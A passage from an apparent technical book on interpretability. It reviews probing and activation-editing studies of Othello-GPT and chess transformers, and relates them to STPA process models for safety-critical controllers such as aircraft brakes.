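Li and colleagues split their positions at random, 80 percent for fitting and 20 percent for testing, so two positions from the same game can end up in different sets and may share most of their discs. Later researchers put all positions from a game in the same set, which is a harder test.

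### From black and white to mine and yours

The linear probes did badly, getting 79.6 percent of squares right at the best layer, against 72.4 percent for the same layer of an untrained network. The non-linear probes reached 98.3 percent on the network trained on synthetic games and 90.6 percent on the one trained on championship games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, in an essentially non-linear form.

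A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same synthetic-game network but labelled each disc by its relation to the player about to move rather than by colour. On Black's turn, a black disc is "mine" and a white one is "yours", and on White's turn the labels swap. On 1,000 separate games, their linear probes were right 99.6 percent of the time at the best layer.

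| Layer | Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Non-linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 78.4% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 77.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

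Nanda and colleagues number the layers from 0, so their layer 0 is layer 1 here. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found the same pattern. Their accuracies with the new labels were all within 0.1 percentage points of those in the last column, and their accuracies with the old labels were below 76 percent.

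The labels mattered so much because converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white takes multiplication, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. Suppose the activations contain a number that is +1 when a disc is mine and −1 when it is yours. Then +1 means black on Black's turn and white on White's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that marks whose turn it is. A linear probe with black and white labels could still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. In Li and colleagues' data about 53 percent of squares were empty, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would be right between 76 and 77 percent of the time. The actual linear probes did only slightly better. A non-linear probe can approximate the multiplication, which explains its success with the black and white labels.

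Hazineh and colleagues point out that "mine" and "yours" suit the task better. The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, and a legal move for either player must trap the other's discs between their own. With relative labels, one version of this rule covers both players. Besides the probe results, both teams found support for this reading in the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. Some heads draw only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's.

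A probe can therefore fail because the analyst chose the wrong variables. The 2022 linear result was correct for the labels it used, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the network had no simple record of the discs. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with a real controller. The designers' table for an aircraft brake unit lists "the aircraft is skidding" as something the process model must hold. A network trained to brake might instead represent how far each wheel's speed falls short of what it should be, and compare that shortfall with a threshold that depends on the runway. A linear probe for "skidding" might then do poorly even though the network had all the information it needed.

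Changing labels until a probe succeeds is unreliable, because anyone who tries enough labels will eventually find one that scores well by luck or because it correlates with something else. The change from colours to "mine" and "yours" is convincing because it follows from the rules of the game, it improved the probes at every layer, and a second team reproduced the result on another network.

Nanda and colleagues also unexpectedly found that linear probes could identify which discs had just flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100. (F1 balances how many of the probe's positive predictions are correct against how many of the true cases it finds, which makes it more informative than accuracy when one label is rare.) A person tracking a game could update a mental board by flipping discs, but this network does not work through a game one move at a time in that way, so the researchers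 could not say what it did with the information.

The network might have held several copies of the board, which would make it hard to say which one was its process model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this by fitting a linear probe that was right 99.4 percent of the time, removing from the activations everything along the directions it used, and fitting a new one. The new probe scored 33 percent, the same as random guessing among three labels, and the paper concluded that the representation is unique. The experiment is good evidence against a second linear copy, but it can't exclude one that only a non-linear probe could read. The 33 percent is also strangely low, since a probe that always answered "empty" should beat it.

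### What 99.6 percent means for a whole board

With an accuracy of 99.6 percent per square, the probes get about one square wrong for every four 64-square boards. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would decode roughly 77 percent of positions without a mistake.

The network errs far less often, predicting an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries. The comparison isn't exact, because the network's top prediction can be legal even when the network misrepresents a square that doesn't affect that move. Still, many of the mismatches between the decoded board and the true one are probably probe errors, so counting every mismatch as a flaw in the process model would give far too many flaws.

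The errors are also uneven. When Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had been in their current state, non-linear probes of moderate size did worst on squares that had changed very recently and on those that had stayed the same for a long time. They suggest that the network's representation of a square is uncertain for a while before it updates, and that old representations are lost. In STPA's terms, the first would be a belief update that comes too late. An analyst investigating an accident usually cares most about the moments just after something changed, so the probe's average accuracy may overstate its accuracy at those moments.

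### Chess, human games and a player's skill

Linear probes had succeeded on a network trained on random games of Othello, which has simple pieces. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the same techniques on the network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that this network had been trained on too few games, and trained two chess networks on 16 million human games played online, about 120 times as many.

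The networks read each game one character at a time in standard chess notation. The smaller network, with eight layers and 25 million weights, made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and won 46 percent of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. The larger, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against Stockfish at the same setting. They weren't replaying stored games, since every game in a sample of 100 differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

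Each square now had 13 possible labels, one for empty and twelve for the six kinds of piece on each side. To label pieces as "mine" or "yours", Karvonen fitted one set of 64 linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's, using 10,000 games to fit them and 10,000 others to test them.

| Network | Squares decoded correctly | Same network, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
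| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The untrained networks' scores are inflated because much of a chessboard is empty and many pieces stay for a long time where they started. Karvonen's scores for individual pieces show the difference from the trained networks more clearly. F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.97 for every kind of piece in the trained networks and between 0.47 and 0.68 in the untrained ones. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar check, in which a linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers left out blank squares and the initial arrangement of the pieces. They probed only at the full stops in the notation, because there is no definite board to match halfway through writing a move. A similar problem arises in probing a physical controller when the process changes between two sensor readings.

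The board was easiest to decode at layer 6 in the smaller chess network and at layer 12 in the larger one. An analyst therefore has to search for the best layer again whenever the network's design changes.

Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, which the board does not show. People of different strengths play differently, so a network could predict human moves better by estimating how good the players are. Chess players have a numerical strength rating called Elo, and Karvonen fitted linear probes to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probes were right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 88.6 percent on the smaller, against about 70 percent on untrained networks. An earlier attempt to predict the rating itself was less clear, with an average error of 150 points against 215 for an untrained network. Most of the players had similar ratings, so even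 a poor method could get fairly close.

The skill result matters because a controller's process model covers more than the variables it can observe directly. Leveson and Thomas include the actions of other controllers, which would cover a driver's belief that the car ahead is being driven erratically. The network had no input that stated a player's rating, and no one had trained it to estimate one. However, Karvonen could find this estimate only by thinking to look for it and having ratings to use as labels.

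### The replication across seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic data, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, so learning to play legally is not limited to one design. With only 2,000 games, their error rates were between 34 and 77 percent. When asked for two moves in a row, even the fully trained models made errors in about 3 to 6 percent of cases.

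It is less certain that all seven models represent a board, because Yuan and Søgaard did not fit a probe for each square. They objected that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how the information fits together. Instead, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's on the same games. They reasoned that if different designs converge on the same internal arrangement, it is probably the structure of the game. The similarity after mapping ranged from 69 to 97 percent.

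The high similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because two models trained on the same games could share statistics about moves without either representing the board. The comparison also had no true board state to check the result against. All the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games. Bart and Mistral matched most closely, on synthetic games, but with that much training both predicted an illegal move about a third of the time, so similar activations are not necessarily correct. Probes trained with labels remain more useful for finding errors in a model's representation of the board, since they can show which square is wrong.

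### Structure shared between the squares

The objection about how information fits together does apply to ordinary probes. Their 192 separate directions don't show that "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" concern neighbouring squares and the same kind of disc. In STPA, the process model includes the relationships among its variables, so an analyst would like to recover those too.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that separates the two ingredients. It learns one list of numbers $r_s$ for each square and another, $f_c$, for each label. It also learns a map *M* that turns the activations into a table *B*, which records what occupies each square. The score for a label on a square combines all three:

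$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c, \qquad B = M(h)$$

The probe uses the same $r_s$ for a square whatever is on it, and the same $f_c$ for "mine" wherever it occurs. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, it still reached 99 percent accuracy, using 56,582 adjustable numbers where the linear probes used 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to the same size with a standard method, accuracy fell to 85 percent, so the difference in size wasn't simply due to waste in the linear probes.

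The lists for the squares resembled a map of the board. When squares were compared by their lists, about 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbours were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54 percent of the variation in how similar their lists were.

Lee and colleagues then checked how much of this the probe might have produced itself. They assigned a random vector to every combination of square and label, then created an artificial activation for each real position by adding up the vectors that matched it. These activations contained the correct discs but no geometry. The probe decoded them with 99 percent accuracy too, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them from the real ones. Rows and columns still accounted for 24 percent of the variation. Some of the apparent map therefore comes from the probe's design and from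 regularities in Othello positions, and the remainder is evidence about the network.

They do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this form. They note that an analyst has to know in advance what structure to look for. This is easy for a grid of squares, but for a controller that lands aircraft, the analyst would have to decide beforehand which relationships its process model contains.

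### Checks on the probe

Researchers used probes to study language before they used them to study board games. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that extracted grammatical categories, sentence length and much else from language models. They warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. The researchers who probed language also worked out most of the checks on such conclusions.

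One control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, which a probe can recover. In Othello, the probe can learn which squares the players have used, and therefore which are empty. Only accuracy above this baseline is due to training.

On untrained networks, Li and colleagues' 2022 probes got between 71 and 75 percent of squares right, while Nanda and colleagues report only about 35 percent for a network of the same design. Nanda and colleagues got 61.8 percent without any activations, by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game, so the 35 percent figure probably reflects how they fitted or scored that probe. Li and colleagues' baseline is the fairer comparison. Measured against it, the trained network's advantage is smaller but still large.

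Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to test how much a probe can learn on its own, which probing an untrained network does not show. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

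| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real labels. But the large non-linear probe could learn almost any labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Fitting it on fewer examples or penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during fitting, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

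Judging probes by selectivity can change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may have scored well because individual words were easier to identify there.

Hewitt and Liang's control needs adapting for Othello, which has no direct counterpart to words. The number of moves played can take their place, because it strongly affects which squares are full. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a suitable control for cases where position in a sequence could reveal the answer. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can still learn how common each label is there but not which state it belongs to. All 50 of the paper's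 main probes beat this control. To apply it to Othello, an analyst would collect every board that occurs after, say, 30 moves, reassign those boards to the wrong games, and fit the probe again. Any remaining accuracy would come from what boards at that stage have in common.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises random-label control tasks as too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has one tag, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped sharply for all three of its probing methods when the network was untrained. The score depends on the network as well as the probe, so low selectivity does not prove that the probe was too powerful. These are reasons to report control tasks alongside other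 baselines, and not to rank probes by selectivity alone.

The danger of an overly powerful probe is especially clear in a board game. The moves determine the board, and a network's activations may preserve the moves. Given enough games, a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the position from those moves. It would then output a correct board that the network had never represented. With a real controller the result could be worse, because the probe might combine sensor readings better than the network does. Investigators would then conclude that the network represented an aircraft as moving when it was treating the aircraft as stopped.

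Li and colleagues' figures suggest that their Othello probe read the board from the network's activations rather than working it out from the moves. Switching from a linear to a non-linear probe raised the best accuracy on the trained network from 79.6 to 98.3 percent, but on the untrained network only from 73.3 to 74.6. A probe that was working out the board itself should have gained more on the untrained network, although random weights may also make the moves harder to extract. The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" are stronger evidence, since a single weighted sum has little capacity to track the flips over a whole game. They still show only that the board is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer network and could decode its board about as well as from the first layer of the larger network, but when they edited that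 board, the network's predictions did not change to match.

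## Testing whether the network acts on the state a probe reads

A network can hold information without acting on it, as Hazineh and colleagues' single-layer network did. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

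This matters for STPA because a process model contains the beliefs a controller uses to choose its actions. Suppose a brake network's activations distinguish a stopped aircraft from a moving one, but its commands depend only on the pedal. The decoded "stopped" could then be false at the moment of an accident without contributing to it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes representation formation (the input produces a readable pattern) from representation use (later computation draws on that pattern to produce the output). Testing for use requires an intervention. Millière and Buckner cite an account of causation in which one variable directly causes another if some change to the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

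### Changing one square

Li and colleagues ran such a test on Othello-GPT in 2022:

1. Give the network part of a game, and use the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. Pick a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. The result is an edited board that differs from the real one in a single square.
3. Shift the activations until the probe reads the edited board.
4. Let the network carry on from the shifted activations and predict the next move.
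5. Work out which moves are legal on the edited board, and compare them with the predictions.

Suppose D3 is mine, E3 is yours and F3 is empty. I can play F3 because that traps the disc on E3. If an edit to the represented board changes E3 to "mine", F3 no longer traps anything in that row. A network that relies on that board should then stop predicting F3, unless F3 traps a disc in another direction. The edit doesn't change the list of moves in the network's input or the network's weights.

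For step 3, Li and colleagues used gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, but applied it to the activations *h*:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(h), B')}{\partial h}$$

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading *p(h)* is from the edited board *B′*, and α sets the size of each step. The derivative points in the direction that increases *L* fastest, so repeated small steps in the opposite direction bring the reading closer to *B′*.

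To score a case with *N* legal moves on the edited board, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong prediction adds two errors because it takes the place of a legal move. As a baseline, they scored the network's unedited predictions against the edited board. They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

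Nanda and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with the "mine" and "yours" probes. Because these probes are linear, each label already has a direction in the space of activations, and the edit only has to add some of it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_{\text{mine}}$$

They also tried erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
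| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors means that at least 94 percent of the boards had none, because a board with any errors has at least two. The results on unreachable boards matter most, because no legal game leads to these boards and the network can't have memorised which moves go with them. Its predictions on them were still at least as accurate as on ordinary boards. The natural explanation is that it works out legal moves from the represented squares. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports near-perfect edits.

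Li and colleagues then used the edit to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about good play. The same procedure could show which parts of a controller's process model a particular command depends on.

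### When the network resists the edit

Editing a single layer often fails because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. When Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, a probe on the sixth layer read the original colour again. They therefore edited five layers in succession, after which the network no longer restored the original colour.

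Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers survives the edit, or that other parts of the network compensate for it, as researchers have seen in language models. An analyst who edits one layer of a brake network and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't use the state the probe reads.

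A further complication is that, from about move 30, the network sometimes had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that this became more common as the game went on, and that it still happened when they required the probes to be correct only on the squares that made each move legal. They suggest that the network has a simpler method for endgames, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move.

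However, board edits still worked in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network may use both methods, perhaps making a quick estimate in its early layers and refining it with the board later. So even a representation that passes the intervention test may not be the only cause of a command. A brake controller could represent the aircraft's motion correctly, use that representation on most landings, and still release the brakes on another landing because of a shortcut that usually gives the same answer.

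### Edits on a chess network

Chess gives a larger test with more varied pieces. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on moves from online games by human and computer players. In nearly 500,000 positions, they took the square that the network ranked highest as its next output and used a linear probe to delete the piece on it from the network's activations. They then measured how much of the network's probability went to outputs that were legal on the edited board.

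The figure was 41 percent without an edit, because the network still put most of its probability on the piece that was supposed to be gone. It rose to 88.8 percent after the edit. A random shift of the same size left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, so the effect depended on the edit's direction, not just its size.

This is good evidence that the activations affect the output, but it is a less demanding test than the one in Othello. Flipping a disc can make new moves legal, and the network has to predict them. After a deletion, a network could score well just by avoiding one square and choosing among the moves it already ranked highly. One example in the same paper is a harder test. After White's king pawn and Black's queen pawn each advance two squares, the network gives 75.8 percent of its probability to capturing Black's pawn. The researchers edited four squares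 to put that pawn back and advance Black's king pawn instead, which blocks White's. The network then gave 76 percent to advancing White's queen pawn and almost nothing to advancing the blocked pawn. Other chess experiments from 2026, however, have produced evidence against a causal role for the decoded board.

Davis and colleagues set the strength of the edit at half the size of the normalised activations, because much weaker edits did almost nothing and edits more than ten times stronger produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) had earlier found, in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, that the strength should fall exponentially with the length of the input. An analyst who adjusts the strength until the output looks right could make a weak theory appear to succeed, so it would be safer to choose the strength on one set of cases and report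 results on another.

A very strong edit can show that a pattern is able to drive a network's output, but it shows less about what the pattern does at the levels it reaches in normal operation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers forced a pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the pattern, but the edit pushed the pattern far above its normal range.

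The edits also depend on the analyst knowing what to edit. Davis and colleagues tried to build them from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to split activations into many separate features. These edits did only slightly better than no edit.

### When an edit opens a new path

An edit can produce exactly the predicted change and still lead researchers to the wrong explanation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports this problem with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, researchers might save a component's activations while a language model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert them while it processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps it recall locations.

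Researchers often patch only one direction *v*, a list of weights scaled to length 1. To patch from run *A* into run *B*, they compute

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

This replaces the amount of *v* in run *B* with the amount from run *A* and leaves the rest unchanged. A problem arises when *v* mixes two unrelated directions, one that carries the information but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

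A brake network with just two activations can illustrate this. Let one be 1 when the aircraft has stopped and 0 when it is moving, and suppose that no later layer reads it. Let the other stay at 0 in both cases, although the network would release the brakes if it rose. The activations are then (1, 0) for a stopped aircraft and (0, 0) for a moving one. An analyst patches the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the stopped run into the moving run:

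$$h_B' = (0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The second activation has risen to 0.5, so the brakes release. But the network never uses this route on a real landing, when a different part of it may control the brakes. The release therefore doesn't establish that *v* is the network's belief about whether the aircraft has stopped, or that this belief controls the brakes, though the analyst would naturally conclude both.

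Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, both when a model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names and when it had to recall facts. The direction for the names was in a part of the network that an earlier, detailed analysis had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They found it by searching for directions that changed the output when patched, and such a search favours directions of this kind. They also found a genuine direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, and they argue that patches there are less likely to mislead.

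The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem. Both teams edited the residual stream using directions from probes fitted to read the board, rather than searching for directions that would change the moves. The results are also hard to explain by a dormant path, which would have to produce the right set of legal moves for thousands of different boards, including impossible ones.

A brake command provides much less evidence, because almost any path that releases the brakes would look like success. An analyst could run a more detailed test by checking that the edited network responds to runway slope and pedal pressure as it does when the aircraft really has stopped. It would also help to remove from *v* whatever later layers ignore and patch again. In the example above, that leaves only the second activation, which is the same in both runs, so the patch would have no effect and would no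 longer be evidence of the supposed belief.

### Erasing a belief

A different test removes the information and sees what gets worse. Researchers fit a linear probe with weights *v* and subtract from the activations everything along that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Now $v\cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so that probe always gives the same answer. A new probe may find the information along another direction, so researchers remove that direction too and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this method to language models and compares the resulting damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Without this comparison, poor performance might only mean that the network had lost too many directions, regardless of what information they carried.

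Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a philosophical account of what probes can establish, explains why erasure results can mislead whether or not the network's behaviour changes. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still be using the information in a non-linear form, since non-linear probes have recovered erased information. If behaviour does change, the erasure may have damaged something else. Information about different variables can share the same directions, and some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more variables than it has activations. For example, removing "the aircraft has stopped" might also remove part of "the wheels are skidding".

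The kind of damage therefore matters as much as the amount. Harding describes a language model that completes "the man with the children" by giving 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are". If the model tracks whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50 percent. If the model switches to "was" and "were" in the same proportions, its performance may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular. For Othello, erasing the information about one square should make the network's predictions less certain for moves that depend on that square and leave its other predictions unchanged.

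Erasing a variable is a useful first check on whether it matters. Setting the variable to a chosen value is more useful for hazard analysis, because an analyst needs to know which command the network issues when it represents the aircraft as stopped. With the variable erased, the network may issue a different command.

### What makes a pattern a representation

These tests can disagree, so researchers need a standard for when an internal pattern counts as representing something. Harding proposes three criteria, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, and gives a test for each. The pattern must carry information about the variable, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the variable.

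For the first, it is enough that a probe succeeds on cases it was not fitted to. The Othello board passes easily.

To test whether a network uses information about a variable, Harding asks whether reducing that information makes the output worse in the expected way while the other variables stay the same. Nobody can check every other variable, so she recommends fitting probes for the plausible ones and penalising any edit that changes their readings. The Othello edits set a square to a new value instead of making it uncertain, which Harding treats as a related way to test an explanation. The predicted moves provide a partial check on the other squares, because an edit that disturbed many of them would usually have produced illegal moves.

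Othello-GPT also meets the last criterion, at least in principle. After an edit, its activations represent a board that differs from the one in the game, and it predicts moves for that false board. But the researchers introduced this error deliberately. To show that one of the network's own mistakes came from a false board, they would have to correct the representation and check that the output improves. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that representation to a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

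Not everyone accepts misrepresentation as a separate criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires beliefs to be accurate, coherent, uniform and used, and considers a further requirement for misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Leveson and Thomas would agree with that argument, since in STPA a false belief leads to an unsafe command only through a control algorithm that acts on it. But an analyst searching for flaws still needs to be able to call a belief false.

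Some definitions of representation leave no room for misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, just as smoke carries information about fire. If representing meant only carrying information in this sense, a network could never represent a moving aircraft as stopped, and process-model flaws would be impossible by definition.

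An analyst needs a standard for calling a state wrong rather than merely different from what they expected. Beckmann and Queloz describe one such standard, in which training gives internal states a function by selecting them for what they contribute to the task. A state whose function is to indicate that an aircraft has stopped is then in error when it appears while the aircraft is moving. Philosophers disagree about whether this still counts as error when the network works as trained but the environment has changed. An analyst using STPA doesn't need to settle that question, because STPA treats both cases as flaws and the analyst looks for the cause either way.

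Harding's test also helps distinguish a wrong representation from a missing one. When a probe of a brake network disagrees with the simulator about hydroplaning, the network may represent hydroplaning incorrectly, it may not represent it at all, or the probe may have misread the activations. Correcting the state should improve the command only if the network was acting on the false value. If it was, engineers can look for what caused the error on a particular runway. If the network has no representation of hydroplaning, there is nothing to correct, and they would have to change its training or sensors so that it can learn one.

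Researchers often correct a network's representation of a variable by copying activations from a run that went well. Harding points out that this assumes the network represented the variable correctly in that run, which researchers would need to check separately. A good landing doesn't show that it did, because the network may have braked correctly for another reason.

The correction test is hard to run on Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games almost never predicts an illegal move, which leaves few natural mistakes to correct. The version trained on championship games makes more mistakes, but Li and colleagues' probes also misread its board state more often. Many apparent errors in its internal board state would therefore be errors in the probe.

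## Recovering the network's rules for how the process changes

A probe decodes the state of a process at one moment. A process model also contains the ways that state can change, and two controllers can represent the same current state but predict different next states. The brake unit that classified a skid as a stop inferred the wrong state because it used a wrong rule, that zero wheel speed means zero ground speed.

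Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a board game in a way that makes clear what there is to recover. Besides a starting board, a game has two functions:

$$V:\ \text{board} \to \text{legal moves}, \qquad U:\ (\text{move},\ \text{board}) \to \text{next board}$$

In Othello, the validation rule *V* requires every move to trap at least one disc, and the update rule *U* flips the trapped discs. *U* corresponds to what Leveson calls the ways the process can change state, while *V* is closer to a required relationship among the variables.

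A network holds rules like these in its weights, so decoding the board doesn't reveal them. Some researchers have worked out what individual parts of the network compute. Others have compared the network's predictions over many moves with what the rules permit.

### How the network updates its board

A first way to study the network's update rule is to compare the boards decoded after two different moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) collected 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc. For each, they found another legal move, by the same player from the same position, that did not flip that disc. The probe's log-odds for the disc differed by about 14 between the two moves. A difference of 3 is enough to raise a probability from 50 to 95 percent. So Othello-GPT's representation of the disc changes when the rules require it, but a network could compute that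 change in many ways.

In 2024, researchers traced individual neurons to find out how Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board. Each of the 2,048 neurons in a layer computes one number from the activations and adds a fixed pattern to them in proportion to that number. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives the example of a second-layer neuron that becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. This neuron shifts the represented discs on B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

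The neuron only approximates the rule of the game, because it responds to occupied squares regardless of who owns the discs and doesn't check whether one of the mover's own discs lies beyond them. When it activates at the wrong time, later layers correct the board. It also works in only one place, so the network needs other neurons to detect the same pattern in other rows. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules of limited scope, but they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them.

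They found something similar for legality. Othello has 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opposing disc and then one of the mover's own. About 75 percent of these patterns belonged to a group that at least one neuron in the fifth to seventh layers detected with an F1 score above 0.99.

The network's design helps explain this. An ordinary program updates the board one move at a time, for up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and can't pass a finished board back to the early layers when the next move arrives, so it has to work out the board from the list of moves each time. Many rough checks running at once may be close to the best it can do in so few steps. The local checks don't prove that the network lacks a general rule. A program that loops over all the squares also performs a long series of local checks, and someone who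 saw only the checks might not recognise the loop.

Still, the finding changes what an analyst can expect to recover, because no single neuron contains the rule that trapped discs flip. The network might have a good rule for one edge of the board and a poor one for another. If a brake controller learned in the same way, it could have separate rules relating wheel speed to ground speed on dry and wet runways. An analyst who checked the dry-runway rule would then learn little about the wet-runway rule.

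### Turning neurons into readable rules

Tracing neurons by hand is slow. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* replaces most of that work with decision trees, which predict a number by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Run 6,000 games through the network and record each neuron's activation at every move.
2. Describe each position by the contents of every square, the square just played and the discs just flipped.
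3. For each neuron, fit a tree at most four questions deep that predicts the activation from this description.
4. Collect the paths through the tree that end in high activation, and write them as a rule.

A rule might be that a neuron is active when C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine, or when some other combination holds. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the tree accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activation. The other neurons may depend on combinations that take more than four questions to identify, or may work jointly.

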